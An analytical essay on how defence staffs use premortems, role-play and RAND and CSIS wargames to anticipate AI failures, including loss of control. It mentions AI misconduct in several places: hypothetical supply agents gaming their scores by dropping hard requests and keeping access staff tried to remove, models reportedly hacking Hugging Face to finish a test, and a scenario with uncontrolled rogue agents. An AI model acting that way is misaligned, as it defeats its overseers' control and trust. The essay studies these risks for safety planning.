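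A lawyer might add that nobody had to review the agents properly. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, explains that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover systems that recommend targets or rank courses of action. Someone could also write that the supply agents had kept their scores from falling by dropping difficult requests. The announcement is consistent with this explanation but gives no evidence for it.

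If the facilitator says instead, "We lost to a rival", participants will write that the rival had better agents, jammed the links or fed the system false reports. An officer who suspects the agents themselves has to explain how their fault helped the enemy win. She could say the agents left the one brigade the enemy attacked short of supplies. But if she worries that in peacetime the agents will hold on to access the staff tried to remove, she has no answer, because no rival was involved.

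A premortem that starts from the premise "our own system acted against us" gives a participant who is worried about the AI agents an obvious opportunity to say so. Participants will start asking what the agents were trained to do, which accounts they could use and who was watching them. They will also miss the possibility that nobody used the agents at all, which may be the most likely failure.

| Possible cause | "The plan failed" | "We lost to a rival" | "Our own system acted against us" |
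|---|---|---|---|
| Officers ignored the agents and worked by hand | Fits | Fits if the delay helped the rival | Does not fit |
| The rival jammed the network | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| The rival fed the agents false reports | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The agents dropped difficult supply requests | Fits | Fits if the shortage helped the rival | Fits |
| In peacetime, the agents kept access that staff had tried to remove | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |

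Nobody seems to have published a test of these three announcements on a military staff. The nearest evidence comes from Veinott's group, which compared the premortem with asking people to imagine the worst case. The two instructions produced no significant difference in the number of reasons or solutions when 72 people judged their own group's plan for an engineering task, but the premortem produced more reasons when 82 people judged a complex and unfamiliar plan. In both experiments, the two instructions led people to different kinds of reasons. These instructions are fairly similar, so naming a culprit would probably make a bigger difference.

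"The plan failed" covers the most cases, but it still depends on people recognising the failure. The agents could deliver every load on time while the staff gradually forgot how to route supplies without them, until it was too risky to switch them off. The plan would still be a success by its own measures. A facilitator could cover this case by announcing that the plan met every target but the commander wishes he had never approved it.

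Some existing premortems consider opposite kinds of failure. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes one for AI forecasters in which the model imagines first that the consensus forecast was much too high and then that it was much too low. Klein teaches a "double-barreled" version that weighs the risk of acting against the risk of inaction, according to ShadowBox Training's *The Power of Pre-mortems*. The Department of War, which regards slowness as the greater danger, might accept this version more easily because the staff would also imagine what happened after they refused the agents. That half of the exercise would presumably be mostly about the rival.

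Government procedures can limit the answers in the same way. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) criticises Britain's national risk register for requiring a likelihood estimate, looking only a short way ahead, leaving out risks below a minimum likelihood and treating AI as a chronic problem rather than a possible sudden crisis. These rules exclude the hard-to-anticipate scenarios that AI may bring, so an official could fill in the register conscientiously and never have a reason to mention loss of control.

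A headquarters with an hour to spare should probably announce "the plan failed" first and "our own system acted against us" second. This order shows the commander whether anyone thinks of misalignment before the facilitator introduces the idea. After the second announcement, participants can still earn credit for the details, such as which account the agents would have used.

### The chance that someone names it

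A little arithmetic helps in deciding whom to invite. Let *p* be the chance that any one participant writes down a particular cause, so that the chance of missing it is 1 − *p*. If *n* people write independently of each other, the chance that they all miss it is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one person names it is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

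Suppose each of the twelve people at the headquarters has a 5 per cent chance of writing that the agents learned the wrong objective. The chance that they all miss it is 0.95^12, or about 54 per cent, which leaves about a 46 per cent chance that at least one person names it. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has published a measurement of the individual chance for a defence staff.

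The twelve are unlikely to be independent, however, because they went to the same staff colleges and read the same journals. Suppose their training divides them into three groups of four, and in each group either everyone thinks of the cause or nobody does. The chance that someone names the cause then falls to 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14 per cent, the same as for three independent people. Inviting a thirteenth officer from one of these groups wouldn't raise it.

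If the engineer who tested the agents replaces one of the twelve, and she has an even chance of naming the cause, the chance that everyone misses it falls from about 86 to 43 per cent. To do as well without her, the commander would need about 17 officers who really did think independently. EFCOG recommends adding "wild card" members, people with broad experience and no direct connection to the project. For an AI plan, at least one of them should know how training can go wrong.

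The formula gives another reason to write before talking. If the colonel opens with his own theory and everybody follows it, the twelve may think like one person, and the chance drops to 5 per cent.

After the incidents of summer 2026, more than one officer in 20 would probably write that an AI system escaped control. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research says that the phrase appears in a California law and in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but that decision-makers still have no shared, usable understanding of what it means. A useful answer would name the agents, the permission they misused and the person who should have noticed, but the chance that a typical officer would give one may well be below 5 per cent.

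A good answer from a premortem can still be lost when the team ranks the risks. At Savannah River, teams sometimes do this by giving each member three sticky notes to place on the risks that worry them most. In a team of 12, a cause that only the engineer understands might get one of the 36 notes. The facilitator should ask her to explain it before the vote, or set aside rare but severe causes for the commander to consider separately.

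A single session may not be enough either, because the headquarters will keep replacing the models behind its agents, and a list made in January may not fit the system it uses in June. Dickinson proposes repeating the exercise halfway through a project, as a "midmortem", partly because teams are more willing to change how they work then. His evidence is only the opinions of 14 executive MBA students, but the idea suits a system that changes so often.

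### Premortems on real defence plans

No defence ministry or intelligence agency appears to have published a premortem on an AI strategy, perhaps partly because the people who run premortems on defence plans prefer to leave no record. In *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (2017), Jim Miller and Todd Rosenblum say they have used the method many times on American strategies, plans and concepts. They have also found it useful on national defence strategies. From 2002 to 2007 Miller led an outside red team that reviewed about two dozen joint military concepts for the Pentagon, and he and Rosenblum say the team and its sponsors learned something new from every premortem.

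They worked quietly, with a trusted group and "without a written record". They feared that a strategy's opponents inside government would use the list of failures against it, that a leak to the press or Congress would undermine support, and that some participants would water down the plan in a futile attempt to remove all risk. These fears are sensible, but without a written record, even full declassification might not show what such a group said about AI. The only evidence we have that these sessions worked so well comes from the people who ran them.

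Klein's air-campaign case is one of the few public premortems on military software of any kind. It led to a change in the product, but the risk it identified was that the software would run too slowly on a laptop. Loss of control didn't come up, and would have been a strange concern for a planning tool of that period.

*The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part III* (Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo, 2023), a short story that offers "a premortem of sorts" on the American effort to field AI, is the closest public equivalent to a premortem on military AI as a whole. Jensen taught at the Marine Corps University and Cuomo was a Marine Corps adviser in the Pentagon's policy office, but they wrote in a personal capacity. The story is set in 2040 and shows the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff driving himself to work while a digital assistant reads him the news. In it, AI has changed little in the armed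 forces because generations of officers distrusted it and the bureaucracy held it back.

An AI system does go wrong once in the story. A marine creeps up on an automated sentry with a tortoise shell in front of his face, and the sentry misidentifies him as an endangered species and signals all the other sentries to stand down. The sentry is easy to fool, but no one loses control of it. *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part II* (Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo, 2023) had told a similar story, based on France's failed radar experiments between the world wars, in which new units and plenty of money don't change how officers think about war. *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part IV* (Cuomo, Jensen and Whyte, 2023) describes the first three instalments as ranging up to a worst case, so the worst case in the series is a military that doesn't really adopt AI.

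The August story fails the first question of the four-question test because it includes neither misalignment nor loss of control. Yoshua Bengio had warned a Senate subcommittee a month earlier that an AI might resist being turned off, so the idea was available. The rival is also nearly absent, apart from a headline about Chinese simulators. Both absences are largely due to the opening question, in which Jensen and colleagues asked what a complete failure of the race to field AI would look like. A military that fielded AI everywhere and then lost control of it would have won that race. They concluded that the armed forces should embrace AI more widely and speed up their experiments.

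The story came with its ending and causes already written, so nobody else could add different ones. It is closer to a contrarian essay than to Klein's procedure, and it gives little indication of what a dozen officers would have written independently.

A list of failures can include both a rival and a misaligned system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out seven ways in which an American push for advanced AI could fail, including misalignment and China overtaking the United States. Under misalignment, it separates the case in which alignment is too hard from the case in which it is easy but developers rush and fail anyway. The paper passes the first question, but its authors were already worried about extinction, as its title suggests, and Mitre had raised loss of control with senators by May 2025. The paper is also neither a premortem nor the work of a defence body. RAND's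 Day After AGI exercises include a backward-looking step, but they are crisis games.

A ministry that wanted to keep its premortem answers secret could still publish the wording it used to announce the plan's imagined failure and the professions of the people it invited. Outsiders could then judge how likely any participant was to name misalignment as a cause.

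## Playing a rival state

An officer who plays the enemy has to decide what the enemy does next and then deal with the other side's reply, while an officer doing a premortem can blame the enemy in one line. Researchers have compared forecasts from role-play with what the parties to real disputes later did, and the forecasts did well. In exercises about AI, the opponent is usually China, though nobody played China in a RAND exercise about a Chinese bid for AGI.

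### Getting into the role

Suppose a headquarters asks a captain to play Beijing in the week after an American company announces AGI. The organisers first tell her that she sits on the party's top committee and wants to keep the party in power and gain control of Taiwan. Then they tell her what Beijing knows, which is less than she knows as an American officer. In her role, she has seen the company's announcement but not its test results, and she can't tell whether Washington believes the announcement. Next, the organisers give her constraints, such as a shortage of advanced chips and generals who distrust their own software. Once she has all this, she decides whether to spend more, steal the model or offer talks, and a team playing Washington responds.

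In the experiments that J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher, described to Knowledge at Wharton, participants also received their roles before they read about the situation. The order probably matters, because people read the same facts differently once they have a side. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) cites an experiment in which people estimated a fair judgement in a legal dispute. Half knew they would represent the complainant and half the defendant, and the two groups' estimates diverged even though everyone had read identical papers. Organisers want this bias in someone playing an opponent.

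Armstrong (2001) advises in *Role Playing* that players should be somewhat similar to the people they represent. For the role of Beijing, this suggests choosing someone who has spent years reading party documents over an officer who happens to be available.

The US Army's *Red Team Handbook* has a quicker tool, the "6 Empathetic Questions", which UFMCS adapted from Ken Booth's book *Strategy and Ethnocentrism*. The red teamer pictures the world from the other side's position and answers, as the other side:

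1. What problems do we have?
2. What causes us pain?
3. What are our ambitions?
4. What have we lived through?
5. How do the Americans' actions look to us?
6. Why do we feel threatened?

The last two questions are probably the most useful on AI. An American planner may think of limits on chip exports as a precaution, but to answer the fifth question he has to describe how they look from Beijing. In a companion tool, "4 Ways of Seeing", a group fills in a two-by-two table with how each side sees itself and the other. UFMCS warns that real situations seldom have only two parties.

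An officer can answer all six questions alone at a desk, but nobody there will do anything she didn't expect.

### Thinking about a role and acting it out

In New Zealand, Kesten Green began testing role-play as a way of forecasting. In his first study, he described six real conflicts in disguised form and asked people to pick the most likely decision from a list. Students using their own judgement were right 28 per cent of the time and game theorists 37 per cent. Other students acted out the parties and argued until they reached a decision, which matched the real one 64 per cent of the time.

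Some commentators suspected that Green had picked conflicts that didn't suit game theory. Green's *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005) therefore added three conflicts of the kinds that game theorists had chosen to study to the five earlier ones in which the parties had interacted. Green and Armstrong's *Role Thinking* (2011) then covered the method between unaided judgement and simulated interaction, which is to think hard about each party's role without acting it out. The 27 naval postgraduate students in that study counted as experts.

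| Method | Conflicts | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students using their own judgement | 8 | 354 | 31% |
| Game theorists | 8 | 101 | 31% |
| Students acting out the roles together | 8 | 105 | 62% |
| Students thinking about the roles | 9 | 107 | 33% |
| Naval postgraduates thinking about the roles | 9 | 101 | 31% |
| Novices acting out the roles together | 9 | not given | 60% |

Guesses would have been right 28 per cent of the time in either set, so thinking about the roles was hardly better than guessing.

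Role-players beat the game theorists in all eight of Green's conflicts. If the two methods were equally good and each conflict were a coin toss, the probability of this would be (1/2)^8, or about 0.4 per cent. The 77 academics, students and practitioners Green surveyed had expected the game theorists to do better, with median guesses of 50 per cent accuracy for game theorists and 40 per cent for role-players. Game theorists who had more experience or spent longer on the task did no better than the others.

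The most likely explanation is that each side's decision depends on what the other side does, and one person can't easily work through several rounds of this in her head. Green reports that executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, role-played rival generating companies. The rivals in the exercise behaved so differently from what the executives expected of the market that the executives ignored the results. A manager told Green that the exercise turned out to be right, "to our cost".

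Only one of the eight conflicts was between states. In 1975 Syria began filling a reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, Iraq threatened to bomb the dam, and both armies gathered at the border. Nine of the ten student role-plays matched the governments' actual decision, compared with six of the game theorists' eight forecasts and about half of the students' own judgements. Ten role-plays of one dispute are weak evidence for applying the method to Beijing, though the results from the other conflicts also favour role-playing.

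The larger difficulty is that every forecaster chose from a list of decisions the researcher had written. The experiments therefore show that role-play helps people choose between known outcomes, but not that it helps them think of an outcome missing from the list, which is what a commander with an untested assumption about AI needs. Green could also describe the parties accurately because the disputes were real and he could check the details. The organisers of a game about AGI have to guess at Beijing's aims, and players can act out a wrong guess convincingly.

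These results suggest that an officer who answers the six questions alone shouldn't have much confidence in her forecast of what Beijing will do. But UFMCS offers the tool mainly to make red teamers aware of their own ethnocentrism, and Green and Armstrong didn't test whether it has that effect.

### Two Moonshots

RAND's centre on the geopolitics of AGI runs two-hour crisis exercises for policymakers, technologists and industry leaders. According to Rich Girven of RAND, the centre had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios by October 2025, using more than 1,400 hours of players' time. That is about 13 players a session, within RAND's stated range of ten to 16.

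The centre ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend 200 billion dollars on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks Washington for direct support. A facilitator playing the national security adviser leads the players as they discuss what this means for US national security and recommend to the president how to respond.

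Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that players wanted above all to know whether China's timetable and the company's announcement were accurate. Checking them required technical judgements that the government might not be able to make for itself. Players also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether reaching AGI first brings a lasting advantage. To speed up American companies, they often proposed capital investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving the companies access to classified data.

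Everyone in RAND's role-play exercise played on the American side, and China's decision was scripted. The players could debate what China would do next, which Green and Armstrong call role thinking, but there was no Chinese team to prove them wrong. RAND designed the exercise to find out what Washington would need in such a crisis, and it may not have needed an opponent for that, but the exercise can't count as evidence of what China would do.

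Players did discuss the danger from AI itself. Some worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity, and favoured speeding up American work or hindering China's. Others emphasised safety and were willing to give up some advantage over China in return for an understanding with it.

This exercise does better on the four-question test than most of the defence examples so far. RAND's summary of the premise includes two bids for AGI but no system that misbehaves, so the players seem to have raised the danger of losing control themselves, and it changed what they recommended. However, they had come to an exercise about AGI, and RAND recruits some of its players from the technology industry, where the subject is familiar. Defence analysts were also discussing loss of control by early 2025, so it may not have been new to anyone in the room. RAND's main conclusions concern how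 well the government understands frontier AI and works with the companies, which it would need to do even if every system obeyed perfectly.

In October 2025, Girven listed another scenario in the series, Cyber Surprise, among the after-action reports still to come, but didn't give its premise or the number of runs. It is unclear from the title whether the surprise comes from a state or an AI system. Either would fit the series, since the attackers in its Robot Insurgency scenario are uncontrolled AI agents.

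### A machine plays Beijing

On 21 July 2026, CSIS ran a game in which members of two House committees played Washington against an AI agent playing Beijing. The agent, described in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

The game begins in the summer of 2027, with Chinese forces effectively quarantining Taiwan. Each side distributed a limited number of tokens across ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five were parts of the AI systems that increasingly run them, such as cargo-scheduling software. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. The agent started with the West Coast ports and delayed them by three to five days. When the Americans protected the main transport hubs, it turned to the companies and software that connect shippers with terminals. In the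 last move, it targeted the data that planners use to forecast demand and assign cargo space.

Playing a live opponent taught the American team, better than a script would have, that protecting one thing shows the attacker what they have left open. CSIS also concludes that a trained agent can mimic Beijing effectively, but one game can't establish that, since nobody compared the agent's moves with what Chinese commanders would do. An agent trained on past operations may also be worst at predicting the decisions that matter most, those in which Beijing breaks with its habits.

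CSIS opens its account of the game with a real incident, in which OpenAI models undergoing a cyber evaluation got onto the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to complete their test. CSIS presents this as a sign of how capable AI has become at hacking, and all its proposals for future games have a human opponent behind the AI, whether Beijing, Tehran, Moscow, Pyongyang or "nonstate actors". The designers probably had no time to work the incident into the game, but they had time to mention it in their recommendations to Congress, which asked for better protection against states.

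Several of those recommendations would also help against a misaligned system. CSIS recommends that contractors limit AI agents' permissions, test that they can restore an earlier version of a model, and keep manual procedures. A headquarters whose supply agents had learned the wrong objective would need all three. So a game about China can improve a staff's defences against its own AI even if no one mentions misalignment.

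### Why the opponent is usually a state

Part of the reason is who asks for the game. One of the committees at the CSIS exercise exists to study strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party, so any other opponent would have been an odd choice. Other partners choose different problems. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) used the same RAND format with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. They put senior German, Dutch and French officials through crises drawn from an international report on AI safety.

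A centre's mission seems to influence its choice of scenarios more than its donors do. Smith and colleagues list Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn among the supporters of RAND's AGI centre, and both are well known for worrying about AI escaping human control. The centre still wrote a scenario about a Chinese moonshot, because it advises on American national security, which such a moonshot would greatly affect.

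The available expertise also makes a rival state easier to play than a misaligned AI. A defence ministry employs people who can explain how the Chinese leadership makes decisions, and it can borrow more from universities. Armstrong advises finding players who resemble the people they represent. A ministry can find reasonably close matches for Chinese leaders, but nobody resembles a misaligned AI agent that runs logistics.

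The methods were also developed with states in mind. RAND created its "Day After" format, which the AGI exercises draw on, to study nuclear proliferation. In 1995 it turned to attacks on computer networks, then a new danger, and set them within a war with Iran over a threat to Saudi Arabia, as RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* recounts. UFMCS wrote its six questions for a culturally different partner or adversary, and like the British ministry's list for role-players, they are poorly suited to software.

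Above all, a state has aims that a player can act out. The captain playing Beijing knows on every turn that she is trying to take Taiwan. Before she could play an AI system, someone would have to invent its aims, and sceptical colleagues could dismiss her moves as the organisers' imagination. Beijing's aims in a game are partly invented too, but they are familiar enough that people rarely object.

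### The case for playing the rival

Remler's *Red Lines* (2026), written for CNAS, makes perhaps the best case for concentrating on China. He accepts that any capable AI system without adequate safeguards carries some risk, but thinks the most significant risks come from the political system behind Chinese AI. At least seven Chinese developers make highly capable systems, sell them cheaply and let anyone in the world download them, and Chinese law obliges companies to help the intelligence services. In his view, Western AI researchers have examined American systems so closely that they have given China's developers "a free pass". If he is right, playing Beijing is an unusual choice among AI safety researchers, though a conventional one in a defence ministry.

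Some of his evidence concerns the systems more than the party. He reports that agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. Any attacker could exploit that weakness, and an agent from a friendly company could have it too. Remler also wants governments to judge Chinese systems by what they can do rather than by how far they trail American ones, and he criticises talk of an "AI race" for hiding this. This is a good standard, but it applies equally to a headquarters' own agents. If a system can run a cyber campaign by itself, its owner needs to know whether it will stop when told to, whichever country built it. Remler could fairly answer that researchers already ask American developers about this but rarely ask Chinese ones.

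IST's survey found that practitioners also tend to rank misuse by adversaries above loss of control. This supports running games about hostile people, but not always playing a state, because criminals and terrorists misuse AI too.

Rivalry could also be what causes a loss of control. In Intelligence Rising, a game about the future of AI, some teams play governments, including China's, and others play technology companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that companies usually end up racing, and often neglect safety internally while stressing it to governments. Governments that think they are losing sometimes take military action to stop the leader. A game without rivals would leave out this pressure, which is perhaps the most believable reason why anyone would deploy a system they couldn't control. However, players who are told they are in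 a contest may race harder than real ministers would.

### Is China racing for AGI?

Two Moonshots makes sense only if the Chinese leadership wants AGI badly enough to gamble 200 billion dollars on getting it within a year. Many people in Washington would find that easy to believe. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an American programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. People who want such a programme for their own country may well assume that the rival wants one too, which would be mirror-imaging.

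Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the House committee on competition with China in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology to strengthen many industries and services, and that their goal is not AGI (Chan, 2026). Some of the committee's members played against Red Kraken three months later.

Other specialists disagree. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* calls AGI a top priority in the party's technology planning. SCSP (2025), a Washington organisation that wants the United States to compete harder, identifies two Chinese national programmes that openly aim at AGI and notes that the United States has no such programme by name.

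Chan and the Jamestown Foundation cite the same two national plans, the 2017 AI development plan and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative, but reach opposite conclusions. Remler, who is not complacent about China, describes AI Plus as a drive to spread AI across the government and the economy, which fits Chan's reading better. Both readings can still be partly right. A large government can fund some institutes to pursue AGI while putting most of its effort into using AI in factories and hospitals. The institutes show that somebody in the system wants AGI, but not that the leadership would risk everything to reach it first.

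China could also want AGI and pursue it differently. Hannas, Chang and Chou, in *Wuhan's AI Development*, report that China's leading state-funded institutes are exploring, alongside large language models, systems that learn by acting in real surroundings. An American analyst who expected a copy of the American effort would watch the biggest data centres and might miss this work. Assuming that China is racing by the same route may therefore be a more serious case of mirror-imaging than assuming that it is racing at all.

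Organisers could use a game with a Beijing team to examine this disagreement, though not to settle it. They could run the game twice, giving the team the Jamestown Foundation's account of Beijing's aims the first time and Chan's the second. If the Washington team did the same thing both times, its players would learn that they were responding to their own assumptions about China more than to anything China did. In Two Moonshots, the moonshot has already begun when the game starts, so the players' choices can't reveal that the premise is wrong.

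### What the race leaves out

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory. In this model, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so they sabotage each other.

In a similar model, each state chooses between racing and holding back, and the outcome depends heavily on whether the designer includes a danger that both sides share. The scores below are illustrative, with the American score first. In the last column, each state that races adds a 10 per cent chance of a loss of control, in which case each state would lose 20 points. This lowers each side's score by an average of two points for every state that races.

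| Choice | Rivalry alone | Rivalry plus shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only the United States races | 4, −3 | 2, −5 |
| Only China races | −3, 4 | −5, 2 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |

If the payoffs reflect only rivalry, the United States should race whether China holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than −3). Once they include the shared danger, it should hold back if China holds back (3 rather than 2), but race if China races (−3 rather than −5). China faces the same choice, so holding back is a stable outcome if each side believes the other will do it.

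Mirror-imaging then does great harm. If Washington wrongly concludes that Beijing is racing, it will race too, Beijing will follow, and each will score −3 instead of 3. The players in Two Moonshots who feared China's lead were in effect using the first column of scores, and those who stressed safety were using the second. Players wanted a way to check China's claims, and the second group had the most to gain from one.

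This doesn't show that the danger is as large as 10 per cent. At 1 per cent, the shared danger subtracts only 0.2 points for each state that races, and racing is again the better choice whatever the other side does. A planner who believes the risk is that small makes no error in reasoning by wanting to race. But if a game leaves the danger out, its players start from that judgement and may not notice.

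Frelinger and Mueller reject the race on different grounds. They think an all-out race is a serious risk to the United States, because it rests on the expectation that whoever gets AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their "Rideout" strategy would make the American AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against an adversary's new weapons, so that the country could survive whichever way AGI arrives. Other RAND researchers support part of this in a paper on what they call the AI pentathlon, arguing that a country that manages AI accidents well could overtake one that took an early lead.

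The obvious objection is that riding out the transition works only if a country can survive a rival's first-mover advantage. If the first AGI let its owner disable everyone else's defences within a week, resilience would help very little. Frelinger and Mueller can answer that racing is also a gamble, since only one side can come first and the loser might start a war. Their proposal departs from the usual view of the race, but it still treats conflict and aggression between states as the main dangers.

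Critics outside the defence world go further. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that America's aggressive approach could provoke a conflict and ruin any chance of a global framework for AI safety. That risk is real, and the scores above suggest why it matters. But American restraint might not bring Chinese restraint, and the United States would then have the worst score in the table. Panellists at a meeting reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) took a middle position. They cautioned against treating the competition as a simple or symmetric race, but stressed that the United States can't plan its AI strategy without considering China.

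In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to connect the two dangers. They think people can benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their own future while living alongside it, and that building the institutions for this requires enough stability between rivals, so dealing with each danger depends on dealing with the other. A sceptic could object that this requires a minister to do two very hard things at once and doesn't help when they conflict, for example when a safety test would delay a system that the armed forces want now. Still, the argument gives a game designer a reason to include both dangers.

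There is a little evidence that the argument can interest readers in China. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published a Chinese version in March 2026, and *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Yuan, 2026) picked out the passage on both countries' shared interest in keeping their capacity for self-determination. Someone playing Beijing could use the centre's commentary to prepare, though a university centre isn't the Chinese leadership.

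In August, the think tank CNAS (2026) recommended an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China's progress, and diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI. The exercise badly needs a team playing China. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that threats to attack a rival's AI projects aren't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons and neither would know when the other had gone too far. A team defending those targets could quickly test that argument.

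The same team might also raise the risk of losing control of AI. Remler describes a party that tolerates no independent centre of power and wants AI systems to stay visible to the state and supervised by it. He is confident that the party's controls are robust enough for it to spread AI widely. A player who took his description seriously might be less confident, because an AI system that stopped obeying would be the kind of independent power the party fears. She could slow her own programme, or ask the American team what it does when its AI agents misbehave, and that team would have to answer. But the organisers would have to let her own AI fail, because she has no reason to worry about losing control in a game that treats each side's AI as an obedient weapon.

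## Playing against an AI that no one controls

An officer playing Beijing can explore what happens when her own AI disobeys only if the organisers let the AI disobey. In a few games, the organisers have made a disobedient AI the main crisis. The fullest public account of such a game is of RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, in which players faced AI agents that no one controlled and the players still had to decide what to do about China.

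### An attack with no known author

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the scenario over two months, beginning in spring 2025. RAND used the same two-hour format as Two Moonshots, which requires no preparation. The players formed the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. They represented their departments' interests but didn't have to imitate any real secretary.

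In turn 1, set in late 2025 or early 2026, someone has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants across the United States. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world. The government is struggling to work out who did it. The players must advise the president on how to respond and prevent another attack.

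Turn 2 takes place a week later. The players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, and that the agents have since spread through digital systems worldwide and started taking control of factories. Nobody controls the agents or knows their goals, and they don't communicate.

The players did not have to think of an uncontrolled AI themselves, because Smith and colleagues included it in the scenario. Smith and colleagues wanted to cover both AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control, since an escaped AI would at first act through computer networks. They "chose to lean into" loss of control, reasoning that it is unclear how it might happen but that people often describe the possible damage as very large.

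### Was it China?

The first issue Smith and colleagues list from the discussions is who did it and whether China was involved. Players in all four runs argued about this in turn 1, because their advice depended on the answer.

If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted a response strong enough to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. They wanted a broad coalition that included China if terrorists were responsible. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. They judged these responses incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking for its close cooperation.

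A wrong guess would do harm either way. If Washington blamed China for something rogue AI agents had done, it would be threatening a country whose help it needed while the agents kept spreading. If it blamed an AI for a Chinese attack, it might show China which US networks were weakest.

This is why players wanted the government to get better at tracing AI-enabled attacks, but a president might have to act before anyone is sure. Leave the terrorists aside, and let *q* be the chance that a rogue AI did it. Confronting China is then a mistake with probability *q*, and cooperating with it is a mistake with probability 1 − *q*. If a mistaken confrontation costs *C* and mistaken cooperation costs *K*, cooperating has the lower expected cost when:

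*q* > *K* / (*C* + *K*)

If a needless confrontation with a nuclear power would be four times as bad as misplaced cooperation, the president should cooperate once the chance of a rogue AI passes 20 per cent. If misplaced cooperation would be four times as bad as a needless confrontation, the threshold is 80 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but the committee should probably spend some of its time on which mistake would be worse, as well as on who did it.

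Players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

The players' interest in China doesn't show that they overlooked other explanations, since a state is an obvious suspect for an attack on that scale and they also considered terrorists and a rogue AI. It would be more revealing to know whether anyone suggested a rogue AI unprompted in turn 1, but Smith and colleagues don't report who raised it. In any case, the players had plenty of prompting, because they had come to an exercise on AGI and, in the turn 1 scenario, the government was already considering whether to shut down digital systems to contain AI agents.

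RAND could learn more by asking each player to write down a suspect before anyone speaks, as in a premortem. The answers would be most informative if the players were officials who expected an ordinary cyber exercise.

### What the players asked for

After turn 2, players in every run said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They wanted to open a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI before any crisis, so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat.

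They also wanted to attack the agents but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They had no rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks. They said they needed to understand its possible motives and psychology to have any chance of communicating with it.

All of these requests depend on an AI being out of control, but many of the others would be just as useful against a Chinese attack. Players in every run wanted backups for critical systems such as finance, food and health care, and a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything. They thought the government was poor at this. It would need to know which machines were in use and get help from the companies that made them, some of them abroad. A compromised machine might also fail to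 respond to a digital command, so some players suggested building physical switches into the machines.

The players agreed less about what to ask of the public. In two runs they discussed whether civilians should help, perhaps by destroying robots and other connected machines that might be dangerous. Some thought the scale of the threat could justify this, but others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis.

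Rivalry between states still mattered even when the attacker was an AI. Players asked for ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage while the United States was responding to the attack. A government would therefore have to warn Beijing against doing so while asking for its help, which is awkward but probably less contradictory than mobilising against it.

In every run, at least some players argued that the country would probably need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled cyberattacks, and they wanted a plan for developing and deploying such defences quickly during a crisis. They may well be right, but the plan would work only if the defending AI obeyed its operators. A devil's advocate could have pointed out that, after what had just happened in turn 2, the players had reason to doubt it would.

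### Who was in the room, and who paid

RAND and other research organisations supplied most of the players.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior RAND or other analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior RAND or other analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
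| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

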